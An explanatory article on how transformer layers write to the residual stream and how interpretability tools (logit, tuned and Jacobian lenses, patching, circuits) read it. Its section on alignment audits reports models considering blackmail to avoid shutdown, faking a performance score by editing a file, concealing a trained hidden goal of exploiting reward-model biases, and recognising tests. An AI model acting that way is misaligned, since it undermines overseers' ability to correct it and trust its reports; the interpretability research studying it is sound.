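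Sun and colleagues also measured the angle between the stream at one layer and at a later one, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). In LLaMA2-13B the values were close to zero over the last third of the network. In DeepSeek-7B they fell below 0.2 after layer 18, but 0.2 is still 36 degrees, and turning the stream that far takes an update at least 59% as long as the stream. Similarity between layers is also weak evidence that a layer does nothing, since the residual connection carries most of the vector over regardless.

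*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* removed blocks of consecutive layers, up to half the layers in some open models, and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. Scores on question answering hardly fell. The paper suggests that either pretraining makes poor use of the deep layers or the shallow layers store most of the knowledge that such questions test. Csordás and colleagues point out that the result did not carry over to math. This somewhat favours the second explanation, because if the deep layers were idle, removing them would not hurt math scores either.

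Their experiments separate a layer's effect on later layers from its effect on the output. They skipped one layer and recorded how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed the later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. They then skipped the layer only at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping an early layer had a clear effect, while skipping a late one had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. Most late layers, then, adjust the prediction at the current position and add little that other positions use. This is close to what we expected from the simple estimate. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division, in which early layers favour frequent tokens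 as a first guess and later ones refine it.

This is compatible with the finding that late layers are expendable, which was based on exam scores. An exam score changes only if the model's choice of answer changes, and a layer can shift many output probabilities without changing which answer is most probable. Csordás and colleagues measured changes in the whole set of output probabilities and took the largest change over all positions and prompts.

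Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers on harder problems, either across the difficulty levels of a set of math problems or across questions that chain together different numbers of facts. They then trained linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same work in smaller steps, though this was only one pair of models. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, a 2026 conference paper on a relational reasoning task, found limited evidence that models do use more layers on harder tasks. Some larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on easier tasks, and models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relations was longer.

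Qwen 3 32B was an exception in the experiments of Csordás and colleagues. It used all its layers, but its early layers seemed to build little on what earlier positions had computed. Much of the exchange between positions began around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of the information.

Extra layers can still be useful. Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones scored better even after accounting for width. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained ordinary pre-norm models at increasing depths, and their loss kept improving up to 256 layers. It got worse at 512, but that was a single run at a shared learning rate. Post-norm models diverged from 192 layers on, and models that normalise both input and output got worse beyond 96. So at ordinary depths, dilution probably wastes capacity rather than preventing training.

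### How much attention really mixes

The relative size of the updates also affects how to read an attention map, the usual picture of which tokens a head attends to. The map shows only the weights inside the block. After the addition, and leaving normalisation aside, the vector at position i is

[x_i + Σ_h a_ii(h) W_OV(h) x_i] + Σ_h Σ_{j≠i} a_ij(h) W_OV(h) x_j

The bracket contains everything from position i itself, including the carried-over input, and the last term contains what comes from other positions. A simple mixing ratio is the length of the last term divided by the sum of both terms' lengths.

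For example, a block might have one head that gives 80% of its attention to other tokens, and an update that is a fifth as long as x_i and splits in the same proportion. If x_i has length 1, other tokens contribute a length of 0.16. If the head's own-token part points along x_i, position i contributes 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. The mixing ratio is then 0.16 / 1.20, or about 13%, compared with the 80% someone would infer from the attention map alone.

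The error compounds if one multiplies attention maps together to trace information across layers. After ten such layers, the maps alone would leave a position with 0.2¹⁰ of its own content, about a ten-millionth, if we ignore what returns through other tokens. With a mixing ratio of 13%, about a quarter would remain. The residual connection helps preserve a position's own content here, as it did against rank collapse.

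Attention maps can also understate mixing. In the two-token example from the beginning, the two heads gave A an average weight of 0.45, but the mixing ratio was 59% because A supplied (0, 0, 0.8, 0) and B only (0, 0.55, 0, 0). Attention weights don't measure the size of what each head writes or include the carried-over input. For example, head 2 gave A a weight of 0.1 but added nothing from A to the residual stream.

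In large models, the sizes of attention updates mostly suggest that attention maps overstate how much tokens mix. If an update is a tenth as long as the residual stream vector, the mixing ratio is only 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%, even if the whole update comes from other tokens. Attention updates shrink halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that maps from its later layers exaggerate mixing especially strongly.

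In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced the learned attention scores with random noise in selected layers of models that process both images and text. With the noise, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 86.5 to 87.5 on a test of whether it invents objects in pictures, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 on visual math. A map of the learned weights in these layers would have explained little about why the model answered as it did. It is unclear how far this extends to text, because the researchers were studying how models process images, and they argue that much of the attention involved is redundant.

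### Old directions and new ones

An update can strengthen what is already in the stream, weaken it, or add something in a new direction. Csordás and colleagues used the cosine between the update and the stream as a rough guide to which of these happens. A positive cosine indicates strengthening, a negative one erasing, and zero a new direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then negative through most of the rest of the first half. It turned positive again near the middle, at about the depth where the updates became smaller. Results from the other models they tested were consistent with this. Late blocks therefore tend to strengthen directions already in the stream, which fits with their role in refining a prediction.

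The cosine gives one number for an update that may do several things at once. In the two-token example, the block's update at B was (0, −0.45, 0.8, 0). Its largest component, 0.8, was new information about A. That information doesn't show up in the update's cosine with B's vector, which is −0.49 and indicates only erasing, because it is at right angles to B's vector.

To see how many directions the updates use overall, one has to collect them over many texts. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, recorded 10 million vectors of each kind and computed their effective rank. First they subtracted the mean and found the singular values σ_k, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then turned these values into shares and took the exponential of the entropy:

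p_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Four singular values with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an effective rank of about 2.6, although the vectors still vary in all four directions.

Attention updates had an effective rank of around 60% of the stream's width, compared with around 90% for MLP updates and for the stream itself. The gap appeared across layers, datasets and model families, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. The table gives two more measurements from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions.

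| Recorded vectors | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention updates | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| MLP updates | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | 100% | 96.9% |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues replaced the vectors with zeros, restored the strongest directions first, and checked how much of the lost performance came back. This makes the result more convincing than the effective rank alone, because a direction with little variation could still have been important. Attention writes to a smaller part of the stream than MLP blocks do, but that part still has about 1,600 dimensions (39.1% of 4,096).

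The output matrix W_O accounts for much of the gap. The heads' mixtures vary in more directions before they pass through W_O, which shrinks some of those directions almost to nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' outputs overlap. When two heads write to the same directions, they leave others unused. So a wide stream has room for heads to write to separate directions, but trained heads within a layer apparently don't make full use of it.

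Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for breaking recorded vectors into a large set of candidate features, few of them active at once. Many candidates start in directions where attention updates hardly vary, and they never become active. In an autoencoder with a million features, starting the candidates in directions where the updates do vary, together with a suitable optimiser, cut the share of these dead features from 87% to below 1%.

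Xi and colleagues tested whether updates on single inputs stay within the directions that the stream already occupies. Their score adds the change in effective rank to the share of the new vectors that lies outside the old directions. Averaged over 15 vision-language models, the score was 0.06 for attention and 0.21 for MLP blocks. Random updates with the same mean and variance as real attention updates scored 0.61. Merely switching rotary position embeddings on or off produced a score of 0.062, so by this measure attention added essentially nothing new. Attention did make the similarity among tokens more even, while MLP blocks barely changed how even it was.

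*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) seems to find the reverse. Eliasof studied multiple-choice prompts in 14 language models. At every layer, he computed the effective rank of the vectors for one prompt's tokens, using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which are proportional to squared singular values. In all 14 models, effective rank fell to a minimum inside the network and then rose again. In Pythia checkpoints, this dip was almost absent before training. For two of the models on three datasets, Eliasof then recorded the stream between the attention and MLP blocks at the layer where effective rank was lowest. Attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP block lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). The signs were the same in all six combinations of model and dataset.

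Part of this result follows from the choice of layer. The effective rank changes little around its minimum, so if one block raises it there, the other must lower it by about as much. The measurement also shows that attention raises it and the MLP lowers it, which is surprising because attention averages tokens together and MLP blocks add new directions.

Effective rank, however, measures how evenly the variation is spread, not how much there is. Suppose the tokens of a prompt vary in three directions, with eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1. The effective rank is 1.9. If attention halves the largest eigenvalue, the tokens become more alike, but the effective rank rises to 2.4 because the remaining variation is more even. If an MLP block then adds a fourth direction with an eigenvalue of 20, the effective rank falls to 2.1 because most of the variation is now in that direction. So Xi's and Eliasof's results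 could both be right about the same model. Neither study shows that real blocks behave like this example, and Eliasof's measurement covers only one depth in two models.

### What later blocks take from an update

An update's size and direction describe what a block writes, but they can't show by themselves whether the update has any effect, because that depends on what later blocks read.

A later block multiplies an update by its own input matrices, so two blocks can respond very differently to the same vector. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Query Lens* for features found by sparse autoencoders. A feature adds the same direction to the stream whenever it is active, but its effects on the attention and MLP blocks above it differ markedly. They propose that each block reads a feature only through a few directions of its own, which they call a channel. They learned low-rank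 linear maps from features to the blocks' responses and report that the channels differ from layer to layer.

For a single attention head, part of this hypothesis is true by construction. A query matrix that maps a stream of 768 dimensions to 64 ignores at least 704 independent directions, and the key and value matrices have the same limit. An MLP block usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so it could respond to every direction. The hypothesis is therefore most informative about MLP blocks, where the model would have to learn a narrow channel. It also concerns how blocks respond to features found by a sparse autoencoder, which may not be the units the model uses.

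If blocks read selectively, an update's length is a poor guide to its importance. An update 30% as long as the final stream could be at right angles to it and in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. Its only effect would be to make the stream 4.4% longer, so the last RMSNorm would divide every logit by 1.044, and the order of the tokens would stay the same. But if the top two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.9, an update only 1% as long as the stream could change the model's prediction by adding 0.2 to the second logit.

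## Reading the model's prediction from the sum

The unembedding has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final stream vector. Researchers can also take the dot product of that row with a single update or with the running sum at an earlier layer. Both readouts need only the activations recorded during one ordinary forward pass.

### Scoring each update

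Direct logit attribution multiplies each update by the unembedding. To illustrate, we use the vector at position B in the two-token example, (0, 0.55, 0.8, 0), as the final vector and leave out normalisation. Suppose token P's logit is coordinate 2 and token Q's logit is twice coordinate 3. The table splits both logits into their parts.

| Term | Vector | Logit of P | Logit of Q | Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
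| Embedding | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Head 1 | (0, 0, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Head 2 | (0, −0.45, 0, 0) | −0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Sum | (0, 0.55, 0.8, 0) | 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.05 |

Head 2 adds nothing to Q's logit, but it lowers P's logit by erasing part of the residual stream that contributes to it. Scoring the gap between the two logits captures this effect, which Q's logit alone would miss. The gap is also useful because softmax depends only on differences between logits. An update that raised every logit by 5 would score highly on any single logit without changing any probability.

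Contributions to the gap add, so their effects on the odds multiply. Head 1 multiplies the odds of Q over P by about 5, head 2 by 1.6, and the embedding by 0.37, giving combined odds of about 2.9 to 1 in favor of Q. Including the final RMSNorm with its scale frozen would divide every number in the last three columns of the table by 0.485, leaving the proportions the same.

*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used this method to trace errors in GPT-2 Small. The model had to predict the third letter of an acronym, and it often failed when that letter was A or S. The researchers scored every head on examples the model got wrong. Head 10 in layer 10 contributed most to the errors, and it was one of three heads they had already identified as responsible for the task.

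### Updates that later heads erase

A high score does not always mean an update matters, because a later block may cancel it. Suppose a third head, in a later layer, reads coordinate 3 and writes −0.72 back to it. Coordinate 3 ends up at 0.08, and Q's logit falls to 0.16. Direct logit attribution still scores head 1 at 1.6, and it scores head 3 at −1.44. These are the two largest scores in the model, although together they add only 0.16 to the gap. The scores still sum to the correct total, which is now −0.39.

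Elhage and colleagues saw hints in 2021 that real models do this. Besides the heads with large negative eigenvalues, they found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They called this "memory management", but their evidence came only from the weights.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a running model. Their model, GELU-4L, has four layers of eight heads and a stream of 512 dimensions. To track how much of an update u is still present in a later stream vector x, they used the projection ratio:

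PR(x, u) = (x · u) / |u|²

The ratio is 1 if the update is fully present and 0 if none of it is left. In the example above, head 1's ratio falls from 1 to 0.1 when head 3 writes.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one first-layer head's output stayed at about 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

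These six heads might have written in that direction for unrelated reasons. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the vectors the six heads use to form their values, and changed nothing else. This raised the ratio after the block from 0.12 to 0.91. So most of the erasure happens because the later heads read the early head's output and write back its negative.

The erasure distorted direct logit attribution. Janiak and colleagues used this method to measure the early head's contribution to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens, and the contribution from the part of the six later heads' output that depended on the early head. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

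Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts where the method would give misleading results. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gives the early head a high score for raising "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text instead, its score stayed about the same. The head writes nearly the same vector whatever the text is about, so it cannot be using the cupboard sentence to predict the next word. The scores of other high-scoring heads changed a lot in the same test.

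Janiak and colleagues chose these prompts because the predicted words line up with the head's output, so the results show that the method can mislead, but not how often it does. They also studied only one head in one small model, and did not establish what the blocks in between use the head's output for. They recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers, because a head that always favours "bottom" gets a positive score when "bottom" is right and a negative one when "top" is right. They also recommend checking the scores with patching, which includes the reactions of later blocks.

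### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream after any layer l:

logit lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(x_l))

The lens gives the prediction the model would make if all later updates were zero. In the two-token example, the vector at B before the attention block is (0, 1, 0, 0), so the lens ranks P above Q. After the block, it ranks Q above P. Up to the scale, the gap at each layer is the running total of the direct attributions, which is −1 before the block and 1.05 after it.

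*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the lens gives words that could come next in almost any sentence, such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The lens assumes that the model already stores information in the direction it will have at the output. This is plausible because the residual connection carries a vector to the top unchanged, but a model can also store information in one direction and move it to another later. Suppose head 1 had written its 0.8 to the spare coordinate 4, and a later block copied coordinate 4 into coordinate 3. The vector after the first block would be (0, 0.55, 0, 0.8), and the lens would give Q a logit of zero even though the vector already contained the information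 needed to predict Q. That information would show up in the lens only after the later block had run.

Real models have this problem mostly in their early layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the covariance of stream vectors differs more between layers that are further apart, and that the lens is biased towards certain tokens. The lens fails altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

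Erasure also affects the logit lens. With head 3 in the model, the lens would favour Q by 1.05 after the first block, although the final output favours P by 0.39. An intermediate reading reflects only the sum so far, so it can favour a token that the model was never going to predict.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and others introduced in 2023, corrects for the change of directions between layers. It adds a trained matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l for each layer:

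tuned lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l x_l + b_l))

Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the last example, training could put a 1 in row 3, column 4 of the matrix, and the lens would then give Q a logit of 1.6 before the later block had copied anything.

How much a tuned lens helps depends on the use. In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made little difference to its results.

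Training rewards the tuned lens for predicting the final answer from any information in the stream, including information the model does not use, and this can hide intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt where the model has to think of Mars to answer "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from a little over a third of the way up the network. "Mars" appeared only lower in its rankings.

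They also found that in the early layers the trained matrix is nearly the identity. Almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers comes from the constant vector, which is the same for every text, so we learn almost nothing about a particular text from the tuned lens's better early predictions.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens. Instead of training a map to predict the output, they measure how small changes in the stream affect it. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit of a very small change in coordinate j at layer l. For each layer, they average this matrix:

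J_l = E[ ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_l,t ]

The average runs over prompts, over positions t where the change happens, and over positions t′ where the effect shows up, which may be the same position or a later one. The lens then uses the average in place of all the layers above:

Jacobian lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l x_l))

If J_l is the identity, this is the logit lens.

Suppose the later block in the example copies coordinate 4 into coordinate 3 in half of all texts and does nothing in the rest. The average Jacobian is then the identity plus 0.5 in row 3, column 4. It turns (0, 0.55, 0, 0.8) into (0, 0.55, 0.4, 0.8), which gives P a logit of 0.55 and Q a logit of 0.8. Q's logit is wrong for every text, since the actual value is either 1.6 or 0. But the average does show that the stream contains something that often leads to Q, which the logit lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues average because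 they want to know what a vector tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts rather than in one.

The standard version for Sonnet 4.5 uses 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data. It measures effects on the stream just before the last block, because including that block sometimes made the readings noisier. Computing the matrix takes one backward pass per stream dimension for each prompt, but is needed only once per model. In the researchers' tests, a version computed from as few as ten prompts beat the other two lenses.

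The final RMSNorm leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, so each token has one fixed direction per layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that a token's rank depends only on the dot product of the residual stream with that direction.

### What the Jacobian lens finds

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that each require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. In the last few layers, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely. The researchers still consider the logit lens very useful in practice, though less reliable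 in earlier layers.

The steps of a calculation can appear in order across the layers. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, the Jacobian lens shows 21 first, then 42 in somewhat later layers, and 49 only near the final layers. On the spider prompt, *J-Space* reports that the lens's top word is "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of Gemma, before the logit lens shows anything relevant.

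Part of this advantage may come from including later positions. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model may already retrieve "basketball", although that is an unlikely next word. The logit lens reads out a prediction of the next word, so it can easily miss information that the model won't need until several words later.

However, the lens reads only a small part of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues approximated stream vectors by combining a few of the token directions, typically about 25. These combinations never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. The rest of the stream may contain grammar, bookkeeping, or concepts that have no single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, can appear only as two separate words, and a list of words does not show how they relate to one another. The researchers could not make sense of some lists.

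### Why the early layers are unreadable

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the Jacobian lens gives noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical reason to doubt the lens. They compare the average Jacobian with the slope of the best linear fit from the stream vector at a given layer and position to the average of the final vectors at that position and later ones. The two are equal if the stream vectors follow a normal distribution, but can differ widely otherwise.

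A function's average slope can differ from the slope of the best straight line through the data, depending on how the inputs are distributed. For example, let f(h) = h², where h is a single number with a mean and variance of 1. The derivative is 2h, so the average slope is 2. If h is normally distributed, the best line also has a slope of 2. If h follows an exponential distribution with the same mean and variance, the average slope is still 2, but the best line has a slope of 4.

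A second error arises because a linear approximation cannot exactly match a nonlinear function. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that they shrink in layers closer to the output. Early layers have the most nonlinear blocks after them, so an average Jacobian describes their effect least accurately. This is evidence that the lens itself is worse in early layers, though those layers may also contain less to read.

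They also found that a small number of position pairs account for most of the Jacobians' size. Averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the lens, which suggests that the standard average includes a lot of noise.

### Use in alignment audits

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to tests of whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, as if the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

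The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words from the stream. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This suggests that recognising the test had contributed to the good behaviour. But removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write such words in its reasoning, which could affect what it does next. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from that of unspoken recognition.

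Other cases had no intervention. Opus 4.5 received invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and its reply ignored them. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" inside those results, which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate it). In a test before the release of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing it. While the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

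These examples are hard to evaluate because nobody knows for certain what the models were computing. A model with a known hidden goal makes a better test. Anthropic researchers had earlier trained one to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal this. At the start of its responses, the Jacobian lens listed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the lens's list for a model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens showed neither word for the model with the goal. However, the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would have to pick them out from a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

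An automated auditor, which is an AI agent, used the lens to judge 18 claims about six transcripts. This tested whether the lens helps when no human reads the lists. In four of the six cases, the agent did about as well as an auditor using natural-language autoencoders, which describe a stream vector in sentences and take much more compute to train. It did worse in the other two. In one of these, a case of reward hacking, it scored 4.5 out of 10, while the auditor with autoencoders scored 10.0. The correct answers came from an earlier study that used those autoencoders, so the comparison favours the autoencoders.

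Evaluation awareness is a use that other researchers have tested. Gurnee and colleagues scored Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens pointed to "fictional" and "simulation" compared with unrelated words. The score separated positions that the autoencoders had flagged as test-aware from the others with an AUC of 0.853. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

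*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports much weaker results. Its researchers used the lens to predict whether a model built for this purpose would produce a certain marker. Anthropic's readout had a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, and a longer word list raised this to 0.717. The longer list scored 0.821 on one benchmark but 0.516 on another. The two studies tested different models against different standards, but the choice of words matters a great deal, and a list that works on one set of prompts may fail on another.

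### Outside tests of the lens

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher for a public review. The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the Jacobians. The reviewer was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a form that many later blocks can use, but considered the lens a rough approximation to it that misses concepts and produces false positives. On this view, the lens is useful for suggesting what a model might be doing and much less useful for confirming it.

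A test on GPT-2 was less favorable to the Jacobian lens. It compared how highly each lens ranked the token the model eventually predicts, using 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Computing the Jacobians from 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same thing in Sonnet 4.5, where their Jacobian lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token. They consider that a feature because the lens is supposed to show intermediate steps. That doesn't explain the second part of the GPT-2 test as easily. At one layer, the test also compared how well the lenses predicted each of the next five tokens, and the Jacobian lens did worse again, even though its average includes effects on later positions. But the test didn't look for unspoken intermediate steps,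 and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the test doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens finds such steps in small models.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) looked for computed facts in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model tuned to follow instructions. They used prompts like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model must work out Texas before it can answer Austin. At the city's name, the Jacobian lens had the state among its top five words from layer 7 of 34 (the median over 25 prompts), while the logit lens had it only from layer 22. A wrong state never reached the top five of either lens. So at least in this model, the Jacobian lens can find a computed fact about a fifth of the way through the layers, in the range where it gave only noise in Sonnet 4.5.

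They also found that, at layer 4, the lens ranked ordinary words from antonym and translation tasks only about 200th at their own positions, and that words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging. A name like "France" has much the same effect in every text, while "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary they used, has different effects that partly cancel when averaged.

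The Gemma results show that whether the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's directions are better for changing a model's behaviour depends on the goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, considers the Jacobian lens's directions useful for this purpose and the logit lens's largely useless. Yet adding a word's logit-lens direction at the last position made the model say that word in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 on, whereas the Jacobian lens's direction achieved this only from layers 22 to 30. When the goal was to replace one country with another at the country's own position, so that the model would later give a different capital, the Jacobian lens's directions worked in 73% of cases at their best layer, compared with 2% for the logit lens's directions at the same layer.

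The model may not use information that a lens reads correctly. In the Dallas prompts, both lenses could also read the state at the last position, a few layers before the capital appeared there. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state with another one at the city's name, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases. The same replacement at the last position produced the new capital in at most 8% of cases, although the lens showed the same word in both places.

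## Changing what is added

Researchers needed a replacement experiment to find out which copy of the state's name the model relied on in the Dallas prompts. The residual stream allows very precise tests of this kind. Each block reads a sum of earlier updates, so researchers can delete one term, replace it with another vector, or change it for only one block that reads it. They can't determine from the sum alone how later blocks will respond, which was Hewitt's objection, so they have to run the rest of the model to find out.

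### One update, two readers

In the earlier two-token example, head 3 reads coordinate 3 and writes back −0.9 times the value it finds, cancelling most of head 1's 0.8. Only head 3 and the unembedding read head 1's update here. The table shows what happens if we withhold the update from one or both.

| Head 1's update reaches | Coordinate 3 at the end | Logit of Q | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers | 0.08 | 0.16 | – |
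| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Head 3 only | −0.72 | −1.44 | −1.60 |
| The unembedding only | 0.80 | 1.60 | +1.44 |

Withholding the update from both head 3 and the unembedding measures its total effect, −0.16. Withholding it from only the unembedding measures its direct effect, −1.60. The total is smaller because the effect through head 3, +1.44, cancels most of the direct effect. The two effects add up exactly to the total because everything in this example is linear, but they generally would not if an MLP neuron replaced head 3.

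If blocks replaced their input, only the next block would read head 1's output, and there would be no choice of reader to make.

### Ablation and patching

Ablating a head means running the model up to that head, replacing its update with something uninformative, and letting all later blocks compute their updates from the altered stream. The replacement can be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the head's average update over many texts (mean ablation), or its update on an unrelated text (resample ablation). The choice matters when part of a head's update is the same on every text. If head 1 also added 5 to coordinate 4 on every text, and later blocks depended on that constant, zero ablation would remove it and produce a stream unlike any that occurred in training, whereas mean ablation would keep it.

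Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a country. The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and saves the head's update, then runs the model on the first prompt and replaces the head's update with the saved one. If the model then gives the second prompt's answer, the update carried the relevant difference.

Path patching makes the same replacement for a single reader. Let s be the sum that the reader normally receives, u the head's update on the first prompt and u′ its update on the second. The reader gets

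s − u + u′

while every other block gets the usual sum. The reader computes a new update from this, and the blocks after it respond to that new update. In a pre-norm model the reader normalises its input first, so replacing a long update with a short one also makes all the other terms look larger to it.

### The component graph

Doing this for every possible reader turns the model into a graph. Its nodes are the embedding, the heads, the MLP blocks and the logits, and each component has an edge to every later one that reads the stream after it has written. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write the input of a component v as

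in_v = Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

Here r_u(x) is the update of an earlier component u on the original input x, and r_u(x̃) is its update on a corrupted input x̃ that lacks the relevant information. The variable i_uv is 1 if we keep the edge from u to v and 0 if we cut it. A circuit is the set of edges we keep. It is faithful if the model does its task nearly as well when only those edges carry the original information.

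The number of edges grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 11,611 edges if each head has one input, and 32,491 if its queries, keys and values have separate inputs. Żukowska and colleagues study vision transformers and give all heads in a block a shared input, which would leave 2,041 edges in GPT-2 Small. With a shared input, however, we can no longer tell from an edge which head in the block is reading.

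They create a corrupted input by removing the object from a photograph and filling the gap with plausible background. Their method then switches edges to the corrupted update one at a time. If the score for the correct class barely drops, the edge stays switched and is left out of the circuit. They test the resulting circuit on classification accuracy, a different measure from the one that guided the search, and report circuits up to ten times sparser than those of earlier methods. However, a different set of edges might form an equally faithful circuit.

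### Paths through several heads

Information can also pass through several heads in turn. Elhage and colleagues had found that no single pair of heads in their two-layer model wrote much to the logits, but many small terms could still matter together. A path through two heads has no activation of its own to delete. To measure such paths, they ran the model repeatedly and controlled which outputs entered the stream:

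1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream instead. Only the direct path from the embedding now reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. The logits now include all paths through one head. Record the loss.
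4. Repeat step 3. Each further run lets in paths through one more head.

A simplified stream that holds a single number, starting at 1, shows why this works. A first-layer head outputs half of what it reads, and a second-layer head outputs a fifth. In the second run, the heads save 0.5 and 0.2, and the final value is 1. In the third, the final value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, but the second-layer head now reads 1.5 and saves 0.3. The fourth run gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, the same as a normal run. The increase over the third run comes from the path through both heads, which contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

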